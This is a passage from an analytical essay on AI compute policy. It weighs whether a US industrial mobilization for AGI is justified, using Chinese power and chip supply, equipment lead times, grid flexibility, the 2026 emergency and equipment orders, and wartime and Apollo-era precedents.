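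Very little of this seems to be for AI. China added 429 GW in 2024, so the pace has not risen as AI has improved. The plants are also running less, averaging 2,406 hours in the first ten months of 2026, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). Capacity rose 10.9% while hours fell 8%, which implies only about 2% more electricity, close to the 1.8% rise in official output figures.

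This may leave a lot of spare capacity. If all 4,160 GW ran for another 214 hours, they would generate about 890 TWh, slightly more than Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster would use in a year. The actual spare capacity is much smaller, because average hours also fall as solar and wind farms make up more of the total. But China could probably supply a great many data centers without building power plants just for them.

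The state also decides where many of the data centers go. Its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program has designated eight national hubs, several of them in inland regions with plenty of energy. Johnson reports that Huawei and Apple have both invested in Ulanqab, in the Inner Mongolian hub. Apple's presence suggests that these are general-purpose data centers rather than an AGI project. The $138 billion venture fund covers high technology more broadly, with robots as a key target. The four largest American data center builders together plan to invest that much about every ten weeks.

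China is shorter of chips than of power. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those, according to figures Chan cites. In 2026 Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest chips, and Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Even if each one matched an H100, their total computing capacity would equal less than two months of Broadcom's shipments. Chinese companies also use imported and smuggled chips and rent computing abroad. At 1,000 watts each, the 1.25 million domestic chips would need 1.25 GW. China adds that much power in a week or two, even allowing for cloudy days and less efficient chips.

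The main obstacle is manufacturing. The best chip factories use extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the United States and its allies don't let the Dutch company ASML sell them to China. Chinese factories have to print the same layer several times with older machines, which ruins more chips and raises costs. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Even so, Chinese manufacturers aim to increase production of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

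Chan describes this effort as "Manhattan Project-like", and the Five-Year Plan authorizes "extraordinary measures" for it. So China is mobilizing industry, but the goal is self-sufficiency in chips, largely because of American export controls. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. That tradeoff looks better on a short timeline, since someone who expects AGI by 2029 should care much more about Chinese chip supply in 2027 than in 2035.

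OpenAI's "electron gap" is therefore a poor reason for the United States to build 100 GW a year. Until China has far more chips, its spare power can't produce much AI. American companies may still need more electricity for their own chips, but that would be true even if China had built nothing. "If everything boiled down to compute and the race to AGI," Chan told the committee, the United States would have "the decisive advantage", which it gained without a national project. China's power would become more important if its chipmakers hit their fivefold target, which would be in 2027 or 2028.

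### How long a lead would last

So far, a huge American advantage in compute has produced only a modest lead in models. In 2024 Alibaba's chairman put Chinese developers at least two years behind. By April 2026 Chan put the gap at "several months or more". In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked fourth among 189 models in an independent comparison, according to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026). American companies have released stronger models since then. The true gap could also be wider than public rankings suggest, because companies can use their best models internally before releasing them.

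American officials attribute much of China's catching up to distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies in September 2026 of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

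Chan takes the second view. He accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious but says they can improve a model only so far, and he points to real advances in efficiency. Many Chinese models, for example, use only a small part of the network for each word or piece of a word. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, or less than 4%. DeepSeek has also found a way for a model to keep track of long texts with less computation, and Z.ai has adopted it.

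Both explanations, distillation and Chinese engineering, count against the claim that compute will decide the race. If distillation explains most of China's progress, every better American model also helps Chinese developers, and stopping the networks of accounts that collect the outputs would protect the American lead and cost far less than building power plants. If engineering explains most of it, developers with a fraction of the compute have come within months of the leaders. The claim is better supported if Chinese laboratories have had more compute than they appear to, through smuggling and overseas rental, but then tighter enforcement would help more than faster construction.

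The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether being first matters much. He argues that a country's technological power depends mainly on how well it spreads a general technology through its economy, and much less on whether it invented it. In his account, the United States overtook Britain as an industrial power by spreading machine-based production through many industries, even though Germany led in the new chemical industry. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, use his argument to call for AI education and help for small businesses alongside research and more energy. They also warn that a race to build enormous data centers and power plants would favor China, which excels at megaprojects.

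If Ding is right, AI+ is a more serious challenge to the United States than a Chinese AGI project would be. China's free models are already popular with developers abroad, and its robot makers can draw on suppliers to the electric car and phone industries. American mobilization would then be aimed at least partly at the wrong target. Wide adoption also takes a lot of compute, but companies can build the data centers for it as customers appear.

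Supporters of mobilization can reply that machine tools never designed better machine tools. Suppose the leading country is six months ahead when its AI makes research four times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it is still six months behind by the calendar, but the gap between their systems is four times as large. The country with more compute could also run more AI researchers. And if the leader kept its best model for internal research, rivals would have none of that model's outputs to distill.

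This is the strongest argument that a lead of months could be decisive, and Chinese laboratories are pursuing the same thing. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu (now Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training". But to turn a wider gap in capability into a permanent advantage, the leader would have to use those six months to do something its rival could not undo, such as disabling the rival's weapons or data centers. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would allow this, and told Thompson that nuclear security experts have "a very hard time" accepting the idea. Still, he doesn't dismiss the race altogether, because he thinks the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma.

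### Europe, Britain and the Gulf

Other governments are also helping to build data centers, mostly for reasons that have little to do with when AGI might arrive. The European Union has set up a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", which are large data centers for training models. Zhou describes the EU's wider aim as reducing dependence on American suppliers, although Europe still buys 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia. The four largest American builders invest about as much as the whole fund in under two weeks, so it could support some European developers but not a serious attempt to overtake the leaders.

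Britain's AI growth zones, where the government offers faster planning decisions and help with power, are meant mainly to bring jobs and investment. They can't easily make up for expensive electricity. In April 2026 OpenAI paused a project in northeast England that would have used between 8,000 and 31,000 AI chips. Industrial power there cost about four times as much as in the United States, and a grid connection could take three to eight years. At 1,000 watts per chip, even the larger version would have needed only 31 megawatts.

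The Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest, and they want income that will outlast oil. The 5 GW site in the Emirates is far larger than anything OpenAI planned in Britain, but it depends on American chips, which the US government can withhold. Its owners can profit from renting out computing power no matter who builds AGI first.

### Signs of a race

A Chinese effort of the kind that the case for mobilization assumes would probably look quite different from current policy. The clearest signs would be:

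- **A deadline.** Central government documents would set a date for AGI, in words that couldn't also mean general-purpose AI.
- **Pooled chips.** The state would take chips from companies such as Alibaba and give them to one or two laboratories for very large training runs. In 2026 the companies still compete with one another.
- **Foreign hardware.** Beijing would drop its pressure to use domestic chips and buy the best foreign ones it could get.
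- **Secrecy.** The leading laboratories would stop releasing weights and publishing research, on government orders. The export controls proposed in October are a small step in this direction.

One of these signs alone would be weak evidence. For example, laboratories might stop giving away their models to make money. Pooled chips would be the hardest sign to explain otherwise, because taking chips from companies that serve customers would directly damage the AI+ plan.

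China could also be running a secret military project, since outside analysts can see very little of its defense sector. But a hidden cluster of a million H100-equivalents would use up most of the chips that Huawei and Cambricon plan to make in 2026, and their other customers would notice. A small secret project that relied on better algorithms would be much harder to detect, and building more American power plants would do little to counter it.

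## Whether plants and chips can be ready in time

Even if China were racing, an American buildout would help the United States reach AGI first only if it finished before AGI arrived. This complicates the case for mobilization, because a shorter timeline makes new plants and factories seem more urgent but leaves fewer of them enough time to open. In the earlier calculation of when building early is worthwhile, a shorter timeline raises the chance of AGI before the deadline but lowers the share of the loss that building averts.

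### Lead times at the end of 2026

Makers of large gas turbines have years of orders waiting. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 GW in July and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci (2026) in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Penrod (2026) reported in August that Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and lead times of three years or more, in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.

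Siemens Energy had also booked 15 GW of new orders in a single quarter. If 70 GW takes three years to clear, the company delivers about 23 GW a year, so it was taking orders more than twice as fast as it could fill them. If orders continued at that rate and output stayed flat, a buyer who waited a year to order would get the turbine about two and a half years later than one who ordered immediately. Output is rising, so the actual delay would be shorter.

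Large transformers take 128 to 160 weeks, according to *Counting Atoms* (Saville, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of a manufacturing technology company. Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates that the supply of power transformers is 15% short of demand in 2026.

Saville estimates that a chip factory takes three to four years to build and bring to full production. Factories for the most advanced chips also need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. ASML makes 48 of these a year, and he thinks doubling that would take five to seven years, mainly because a single German company, Zeiss, polishes the machines' mirrors.

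A memory factory takes about as long to build as a chip factory. Micron began building one in Idaho in 2023 and planned to produce its first wafers there in 2027. Advanced packaging is quicker to expand, and TSMC set out to double its packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. A reasonable guess is that a new packaging line takes one to two years.

Expanding the grid takes longer than building most factories. In 2025, Anthropic put the time to connect a new power plant at four to six years, and the time for a transmission line at more than ten. The newest American nuclear reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, each took a little over ten years from first concrete to commercial operation. China builds reactors in about six years, but with crews and suppliers that go straight from one project to the next.

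### Orders placed in January 2027

Suppose a government places all its orders in January 2027. The table compares the delivery dates with three possible arrival dates for AGI, the end of 2028, 2030 and 2035.

| Asset | Lead time | Ready | Before AGI in 2028? | In 2030? | In 2035? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packaging line | 1-2 years | 2028 | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Gigawatt data center, without its power supply | 18-24 months | July 2028 to January 2029 | Barely | Yes | Yes |
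| Large transformer | 128-160 weeks | Mid-2029 to early 2030 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chip or memory factory | 3-4 years | Early 2030 to early 2031 | No | Barely | Yes |
| Large gas turbine | 3-6 years | Early 2030 to early 2033 | No | A few | Yes |
| Grid connection for a power plant | 4-6 years | Early 2031 to early 2033 | No | No | Yes |
| Double the output of lithography machines | 5-7 years | 2032 to 2034 | No | No | Yes |
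| Transmission line | Over 10 years | 2037 or later | No | No | No |
| Nuclear reactor | Over 10 years | 2037 or later | No | No | No |

If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, the orders will produce some buildings and packaging lines in time, but very little else. A data center that opened in July 2028 could finish a 100-day training run by October, but its chips and electricity would have to come from orders placed before 2027. The new transformers, turbines and chip factories could be used only after AGI arrived.

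If AGI arrived at the end of 2030, the transformers would be in place. A turbine delivered in early 2030 might be running by then, but a power plant's grid connection would probably come later, so the turbine would have to supply a data center directly. The fastest-built chip factory would have produced few chips ready for use, since chips must also be packaged and installed.

On a 2035 timeline, nearly everything arrives in time except the reactors and transmission lines, but there is also much less need to hurry. Even a buyer facing a six-year wait for a turbine could order in January 2029 and have it by January 2035.

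Delaying an order by a year therefore changes what exists before AGI only if AGI arrives between the two delivery dates. For a turbine with a steady four-year lead time, those dates are January 2031 and January 2032. If the queue is lengthening, they are more than a year apart, which is the best reason to order turbines early.

Serious forecasters spread their estimates over a range of dates. Someone might give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 30% in 2029 or 2030, 20% between 2031 and 2035, and 10% later. On this forecast, a factory that opens in January 2031 has a 30% chance of being ready before AGI, and a transmission line finished in 2037 has less than a 10% chance. These odds might still justify building the factory, but they are much worse than the urgency of the forecast suggests.

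Capacity that arrives after AGI would still be useful for running copies of it. Demand for turbines would be high once AGI existed, so a delivery slot reserved in 2027 could be very valuable in 2029. This supports paying deposits more than it supports rushing to build whole plants.

### What can be ready sooner

The quickest way to get power is often to bypass the grid. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got its first Memphis data center running in about four months by using an existing factory building and bringing in gas turbines on trailers. Neighbors objected to the turbines' pollution. Small generators also burn more gas than combined-cycle plants to produce the same amount of electricity.

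Batteries are also quick to install. Americans installed a record 20.2 gigawatt-hours of them in the second quarter of 2026, according to St. John's *Trump emergency order casts uncertainty over grid battery growth*. A 1 GW data center uses one gigawatt-hour every hour, so that quarter's batteries could power 10 GW of data centers through a two-hour peak. They have to charge at other times, so they help most on grids that are short of power for only a few hours a day. Keith Martin, an energy lawyer interviewed by St. John, sees no clear alternative to solar, wind and storage for adding supply during the rest of President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

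Spreading a training run over several sites would also make power easier to find, as Aschenbrenner noted. Google's 2023 technical report on its first Gemini models describes training the largest one across multiple data centers, so the method works at some scale. However, the developer has to pay for fast links between the sites.

### Data centers that cut demand at peak hours

Grids are built to meet demand in the few hours a year when it is highest, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris et al., 2025), estimated how many new data centers could use that idle capacity if they cut their demand during peak hours.

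The researchers took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid regions, which together cover about 95% of the country's peak demand. They added a constant new load to each region and assumed that whenever total demand exceeded the region's existing seasonal peak, the new customers would cut their use by the difference. They then increased the new load until those cuts reached a chosen share of the electricity the new customers would have used in a year without them.

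| Share of the new load's electricity lost to cuts | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

Even the smallest result is larger than Anthropic's 50 GW target. The cuts are also shallow. A 0.25% loss equals 22 hours a year at full power, and spreading it over 85 hours means cutting about a quarter of the load at a time. At the Institute for Progress's capital costs, this loss would waste about $28 per chip per year.

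Norris and colleagues estimated the room under peak demand, but the electricity to fill it would still have to be generated and delivered. Running 76 GW almost all year would take about 664 TWh, so existing plants would have to raise the country's total generation by roughly 16%. The study doesn't model transmission bottlenecks, and it uses only demand data, so it doesn't account for power plants that are out of service.

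That last omission mattered in October 2026 in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM expected a peak of about 113 GW on October 14, 55 GW below the record set in July. But *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026) reports that about 61 GW of generation was out, mostly for planned maintenance, and only 66% of the fleet was available. The available capacity was therefore about 118 GW, so the actual margin was about 5 GW.

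Norris and colleagues found room for about 18 GW of flexible load in PJM at the 0.5% level. On that afternoon in October, 18 GW of new data centers would have had to cut most of their demand. Souder, who runs PJM's system operations, writes that on nine days in 2026 PJM called on customers who are paid to reduce their power use. It had done so on eight days in the ten years from 2015 to 2024.

The study's totals are therefore probably too high for 2026, partly because some of the new load has already arrived. The idea is still sound, because nine bad days a year are a nuisance for a data center, while a five-year wait for a power plant could make the data center useless on a short timeline.

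### The October emergency order

Most large data centers already have backup generators. On October 11, PJM asked the Energy Department for emergency powers, and it had them by the next day. From October 13 to 16, the order let power plants exceed the limits in their environmental permits and let PJM move data centers and other large users onto backup power, according to PJM (2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) estimates that the country has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation.

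The legal basis is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary require electricity generation in an emergency. This was the ninth order of the year allowing PJM to use large customers' backup generators, but PJM has never used that authority. It came close on the evening of July 2, according to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026). That July order allowed PJM to turn to backup generators only as a last resort before cutting off other customers, and it exempted hospitals, emergency call centers, water plants and similar facilities.

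These orders protect households during a heat wave, but they do little to get new data centers connected. Under the July order, the backup generators "shall not be considered a capacity resource", so PJM can't count them toward the supply it needs. Planners also can't rely on a four-day emergency power for a connection that has to last for decades. A commitment in a data center's connection contract to switch to its own generators would be much more useful, because planners could rely on it before they approved the site.

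Federal regulators have started to allow something similar. In December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered PJM to offer new kinds of service to large users beside power plants. One is non-firm service, which the grid operator can interrupt when capacity is short. Mondaq reports that the new options are meant to connect data centers faster.

### What government can shorten

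Lead time includes both the wait for work to start and the work itself. Governments can quickly shorten the wait, at least for the customers they favor, but how long the work takes depends mostly on factories, tools and people.

| Bottleneck | What an order can change | What stays slow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permits | Which federal reviews apply, and their deadlines | Lawsuits, and state and local approval on private land |
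| Grid connections | Who goes first, and on what terms | New lines and substations |
| Nuclear reactors | Parts of licensing | Construction, and training crews that have never built one |
| Turbines and transformers | Who gets the next one | Total output |
| Chip and memory factories | Permits and financing | Construction, special tools and getting defects down |
| Packaging | Permits and financing | Installing tools, though this is faster than for chip factories |
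| Skilled labor | Which projects get the workers | Training |

Changing rules can take a while too. FERC opened its case on data centers beside PJM's power plants in February 2025 and issued its main order ten months later, according to National Law Review's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* (2025). FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026) shows that it was still dealing with requests to reconsider parts of that order in June 2026. That is slow for a two-year timeline, though far faster than building a transmission line.

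PJM's attempt to buy emergency supply has gone less smoothly. It had planned to accept offers from September 30, but FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). Utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users. By November the purchase looked likely to shrink from 6,800 MW, perhaps to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). A government that had forced the full purchase through in September might have bought ten times as much as PJM needed.

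Factory output responds even more slowly. Saville considers a case in which each bottleneck gets 125,000 workers and unlimited political priority, with no regulatory delay. He estimates that it would still take three to four years to expand transformer supply, four to five years to expand gas turbine supply, and three to five years to get even basic relief from the shortage of machinists. If that effort began in January 2027, it would produce none of these results before 2030.

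His more convincing reason for the delay is that a new foundry spends two to three years reducing the number of turbine blades it has to reject. He also notes that each blade is a single metal crystal that takes 48 to 72 hours to solidify, but this alone can't explain a delay of years, because a company can run many furnaces at once. His transformer estimate seems inconsistent with the current wait of about three years, unless he means the time needed to expand the industry. A single buyer at the front of the queue doesn't have to wait for that expansion. These are one executive's estimates, but they fit what manufacturers are doing. Siemens Energy plans to expand its transformer capacity by 50% and expects that to take until 2030.

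Manufacturers are also responding to demand without government orders. Patel (2026) reports in *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* that the Italian company Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US turbine market while its larger competitors expand. Siemens Energy thinks high demand for turbines could last through 2035, Penrod (2026) reports in *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*. A federal promise to buy turbines would help a company more if it feared an early slump in demand.

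Priority ratings work faster because they only reorder the queue. Berg and Ho's hypothetical national project would have got much of its power this way. While power transformers are 15% short, a rating can get an AI company the one it needs, but another buyer then goes without. A US rating also has no legal force over a factory in South Korea, and about half of American transformer imports come from South Korea, Mexico and Canada.

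On the shortest timelines, then, mobilization mostly means taking equipment that others have already ordered. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy have orders for about 186 GW of turbines, some of which will arrive in 2027 and 2028. A government that expects AGI in 2028 could get turbines in time only by claiming some of these, while one that expects AGI in 2035 can pay for new factories instead.

### The August order on grid equipment

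Federal action can also lengthen the wait. In a White House order of August 26, 2026, President Trump declared a national emergency to protect the high-voltage grid from foreign interference. The order lets the Energy Department block purchases of equipment linked to China and certain other countries if the department finds a serious security risk. The equipment includes transformers, turbines, inverters, grid batteries and some of the backup power systems that data centers use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

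The order isn't a blanket ban, but it took effect immediately, and the detailed rules are not due until December 24. A developer who buys Chinese batteries this autumn may later be unable to install them. The department can also set conditions on equipment that is already running.

Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026) finds that batteries are the most exposed type of grid hardware. In the year to June 2026, China supplied 50% of American lithium-ion battery imports by value, compared with 3% of transformer imports and under 1% of circuit breaker imports. South Korea supplied 15% of the batteries and Japan 13%. To replace Chinese batteries completely, other foreign suppliers would have to double their combined sales to the United States, unless American factories filled part of the gap.

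| Equipment | China's share of US imports | Other large suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 50% | South Korea 15%, Japan 13% |
| Transformers | 3% | South Korea, Mexico and Canada: 48% together |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | Under 1% | South Korea, Mexico and Canada: 74% together |

Wood Mackenzie is more worried about transformers. It says utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers for years, but data centers have bought Chinese units to shorten their wait, particularly the largest ones, which are scarcest. Both analyses could be right, since 3% of all transformer imports could include many of the large units that data centers need. It is also unclear how far the order applies to equipment on a data center's own site.

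BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects many grid battery projects to be delayed and some to be canceled, according to Utility Dive. More than 23 GW of large storage projects had already secured financing or started construction, and St. John quotes a BloombergNEF analyst saying some of them could be at risk in the worst case. New American factories should soften the effect over time. Four battery plants opened in the first eight months of 2026, and BloombergNEF expected a few more by the end of the year.

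The order's defenders have a serious argument. The Atlantic Council calls the president's assessment of the danger "directionally right" and describes energy infrastructure as a weak point for national security. *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) describes industry groups that also support the aim but think the government should judge equipment by what it can do instead of where it comes from. Anyone who expects rivals to sabotage American AI projects has even more reason to keep remotely controlled Chinese equipment away from those projects.

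But the order most affects batteries, one of the few kinds of equipment that could arrive before 2029. Batteries would let data centers draw less power from the grid without switching off chips, which makes flexible connections much more attractive. According to Rystad Energy, the order cites the growth of data centers and AI as a reason a supply disruption would now threaten national security. The growth of AI is therefore a reason both to build faster and to restrict what builders can buy.

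Much of the conflict could disappear if the December rules distinguish battery cells from the software and controls that an attacker could use. Martin suggests that developers could buy "dumb" equipment from China and get the controls elsewhere. Some manufacturers make it hard to replace their control systems, so this would probably take some redesign.

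## Whether the historical comparisons hold

Supporters of mobilization can answer doubts about construction times by pointing to the atomic bomb. President Roosevelt gave final approval to build one in December 1942, and the United States tested it 31 months later, which is about as long as a buyer now waits for a large transformer. The congressional commission on China compared its plan to the Manhattan Project, as did President Trump in his Genesis Mission order. Other advocates prefer comparisons to Apollo, the factories of the Second World War or the railway booms.

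These efforts are evidence about AI only if whatever made them fast is available again. The last row of the table shows the AI buildout for comparison.

| Effort | Defined goal? | One buyer? | Share of GDP | Bottleneck the state removed | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | Yes: a working bomb | Yes | 0.4% in the peak year | Access to scarce materials | 1946, after the bomb worked |
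| Apollo | Yes: a Moon landing and safe return | Yes | 0.4% in the peak year | Money and engineers | Last landing in 1972 |
| War Production Board | Broad: enough munitions to win | No: several agencies and allies | About 40% in 1944, for all war spending | Civilian claims on factories and metals | Late 1945 |
| SEMATECH | Partly: catch up with Japan in chipmaking | No: 14 companies | About 0.004% a year | Cost of shared research | Federal money stopped after fiscal 1996 |
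| Operation Warp Speed | Yes: 300 million vaccine doses | Nearly | About 0.1% in total | Manufacturers' financial risk | 2021 |
| British railways, 1840s | No | No | About 4% a year on average | Landowners' refusal to sell | Crash in the late 1840s |
| US telecoms, 1990s | No | No | 1.2% in 2000 | Legal limits on competition | Crash after 2000 |
| AI buildout | No agreed test for AGI | No | 3.6% a year, projected for 2025 to 2032 | Some federal permits so far | Still growing |

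### Two figures for Apollo

The 0.4% figures come from the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Berg and Ho used 0.8% for the Apollo years, which gave them a budget of $244 billion a year for their hypothetical AI project. Both figures are right, but 0.8% covers all of NASA, including its weather satellites and planetary probes.

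Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending in 1966, its peak year. NASA as a whole took roughly 4.4% that year, according to CBS News' *Apollo 11*, so its share of GDP was also about twice Apollo's. From 1960 to 1973, Apollo accounted for $25.8 billion of NASA's $49.4 billion, or 52%, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. The ratio varies between accounts, however, as the Congressional Research Service also gives Apollo $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in fiscal 1966, or two-thirds.

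A project as large as Apollo alone, or as the Manhattan Project at its peak, would therefore cost about $122 billion a year today. That budget would halve the training run in Berg and Ho's spending formula, to about 6×10²⁸ FLOP.

The four largest data center builders plan to invest roughly $730 billion in 2026. Apricitas, an economics newsletter, ranks the AI boom among the largest investments in American history as a share of the economy, far above both projects. The Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Even after adjusting for inflation, those four companies now spend that much in under three weeks.

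In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls the 0.4% figure "surprisingly small" and uses it to show that a rich country could afford far more. Companies already spend far more on AI, so any lessons these projects offer for AI are probably in what the government did besides fund them.

### One goal and one customer

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each had a single clear goal, and the government was the only customer. The Congressional Research Service thinks these features limit how far other programs can copy the two projects. A working bomb and a crew's safe return from the Moon counted as successes even though neither could be sold.

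The Manhattan Project's managers could pay almost anything for speed. Nobody knew which bomb fuel would be easier to produce, so the project built plants for both enriched uranium and plutonium. Its cost reached $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate, and congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank check while knowing almost nothing about the work. It could also use a AAA priority rating to get ahead of other military orders. Copper was still short, so the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make its magnets.

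James Webb, who ran NASA, had to plan for a less patient Congress. He worried that the sense of crisis would fade, so he padded his early cost estimates so the program could survive cuts, according to the NASA history *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. NASA's appropriations did peak early, in fiscal 1965, four years before the first landing, according to another history, *Where No Man Has Gone Before*.

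Federal energy research after the 1973 oil embargo may be a closer match for AI data centers and power plants. It cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than Apollo's $98 billion, and has a much weaker reputation. Its managers wanted technology that was diverse, clean and profitable, and these goals sometimes conflicted. Private customers also had to want the results. One part of the effort, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, supported large projects that industry considered too risky. It closed in 1986, after oil prices fell.

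A federal program to build gigawatts of capacity for AI could also end up with useless plants, as the synthetic fuels program did, if the cost of running AI models fell faster than demand grew. But private companies are eager to finance AI, whereas they mostly avoided synthetic fuels. This makes an AI program less likely to fail in that way, but also less necessary.

Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine program of 2020, combined one main customer with several competing companies. The government aimed for 300 million doses, with the first ready by January 2021. It ordered doses and paid for factories before trials had shown which vaccines worked, at a cost of roughly $18 billion by late 2020. Regulators authorized the first vaccine in December 2020.

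The vaccine program is a good precedent for spending money before the evidence is in, as a short timeline would require. A factory for a failed vaccine would have been a small loss compared with the cost of a longer pandemic. But trials showed within months whether the vaccines worked, and AGI has no equivalent test. The method would be much better suited to equipment that a government can specify exactly, such as electrical transformers, than to AGI itself.

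### How slowly the war economy took shape

Pham wants an AGI consortium modeled partly on the War Production Board, and in Hamiltonian Journal he calls the wartime partnership between government and business "ruthlessly efficient." Gropman's *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* (1996), a history Pham cites, describes a much messier partnership.

Roosevelt set up the first agency to study mobilization in August 1939. He then created a series of others with overlapping powers, including the War Production Board in January 1942. He did not give one office the final say over the others until May 1943, 45 months after he set up the first agency. At the same pace, a mobilization that began in January 2027 would not have one office in charge until October 2030.

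Manufacturers generally preferred to sell to civilians. When one official ordered cuts in car production in July 1941, industrialists at another agency objected and Roosevelt had to step in. The last civilian car left the production line in February 1942, two months after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The priority system also broke down. So many orders received the A-1 rating that officials created A-1-A above it. When too many orders received that rating as well, they introduced a scale from A-1-A to A-1-J, and later an AA band above that scale. The congressional commission's proposed DX rating for AI would encourage the same inflation of ratings.

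The Controlled Materials Plan, which took full effect in the third quarter of 1943, worked better. It went roughly like this:

1. Contractors listed the steel, copper and aluminum they needed for each product, including what their suppliers needed.
2. The agencies buying the products added up the lists and sent the totals to the War Production Board.
3. The Board compared the totals with the expected supply and divided the metal among the agencies.
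4. The agencies passed their shares back down to the contractors.

Under the Defense Production Act, this would be an allocation rather than a priority rating. Allocation depends on knowing what everyone needs, which the wartime government was slow to learn. Military planners estimated that an army of four million would need 25,000 tons of copper over two years, when the real figure was nearly a million tons. Forecasts of data center demand may be no better, judging by how quickly the expected size of PJM's emergency purchase fell.

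The plan also took many thousands of people to run. The War Production Board inherited about 6,000 employees and had 18,000 six months later.

Bad planning wasted some of the effort. The government switched locomotive plants to making tanks when it needed locomotives more, and it helped build factories that had no prospect of getting raw materials. Building a data center without a grid connection would repeat the second mistake.

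The United States still raised its annual aircraft production from 5,865 in 1939 to 96,379 in 1944. Munitions production peaked in November 1943, just under two years after Pearl Harbor. An advocate could fairly say that a country in real danger can transform its industry quickly, even with bad management.

The United States began its Second World War mobilization with idle workers and factories it could convert. Unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to under 700,000 in 1944, and carmakers produced more than half of the aircraft engines and all of the army's trucks. Even The American Prospect, which admires the wartime effort, describes it as the mobilization of "an idle economy". Today the equivalent workers are busy and turbine factories have no spare capacity. OpenAI's plans alone would need about a fifth of the country's skilled tradespeople.

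For chips, the nearest equivalent to the car factories is the TSMC production lines that make phone processors. Converting them would increase the supply of AI chips faster than building new factories. But most of them are in Taiwan, where the US government can't simply order the change, and AI companies can already outbid phone makers for capacity.

Gropman denies that wartime production was a "miracle", noting that industrial output rose 45% from 1941 to 1944, compared with 38% in peacetime from 1921 to 1924. The comparison is a little unfair, because rearmament had already raised output by 1941, while 1921 was a recession year. He is more convincing when he attributes the large increase in weapons production to converted factories and government money for new ones.

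Economists have also questioned the long-term benefits of wartime mobilization. In *World War II*, Jaworski and Fishback (2014) emphasize the substantial costs of mobilizing the economy. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, Field (2018) argues that wartime mass production had little relevance afterwards, because the country never again needed that mix of products. Power plants, however, should keep their value much better than bombers did.

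### SEMATECH's narrower job

SEMATECH, the chip research consortium, is the other main model for Pham's plan. Fourteen American chipmakers paid half of its $200 million annual budget, and the Defense Department paid the rest. A budget equal to the same share of the economy today would be a little over $1 billion a year.

SEMATECH probably deserves less credit than Pham gives it for the US chip industry's return to global leadership by the early 1990s. American companies also benefited from a 1986 trade agreement with Japan, strong demand for their microprocessors, and Japan's economic slump after 1990.

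SEMATECH improved manufacturing methods that its members could all use, and it didn't have to supply them with electricity or land. It is therefore a good precedent for the part of Pham's consortium that would pay for shared safety research, but it provides little evidence about whether the consortium could get transmission lines built. SEMATECH's board voted in 1994 to stop taking federal money after fiscal 1996, which shows that an industry consortium can give up a subsidy.

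### Railways and fiber

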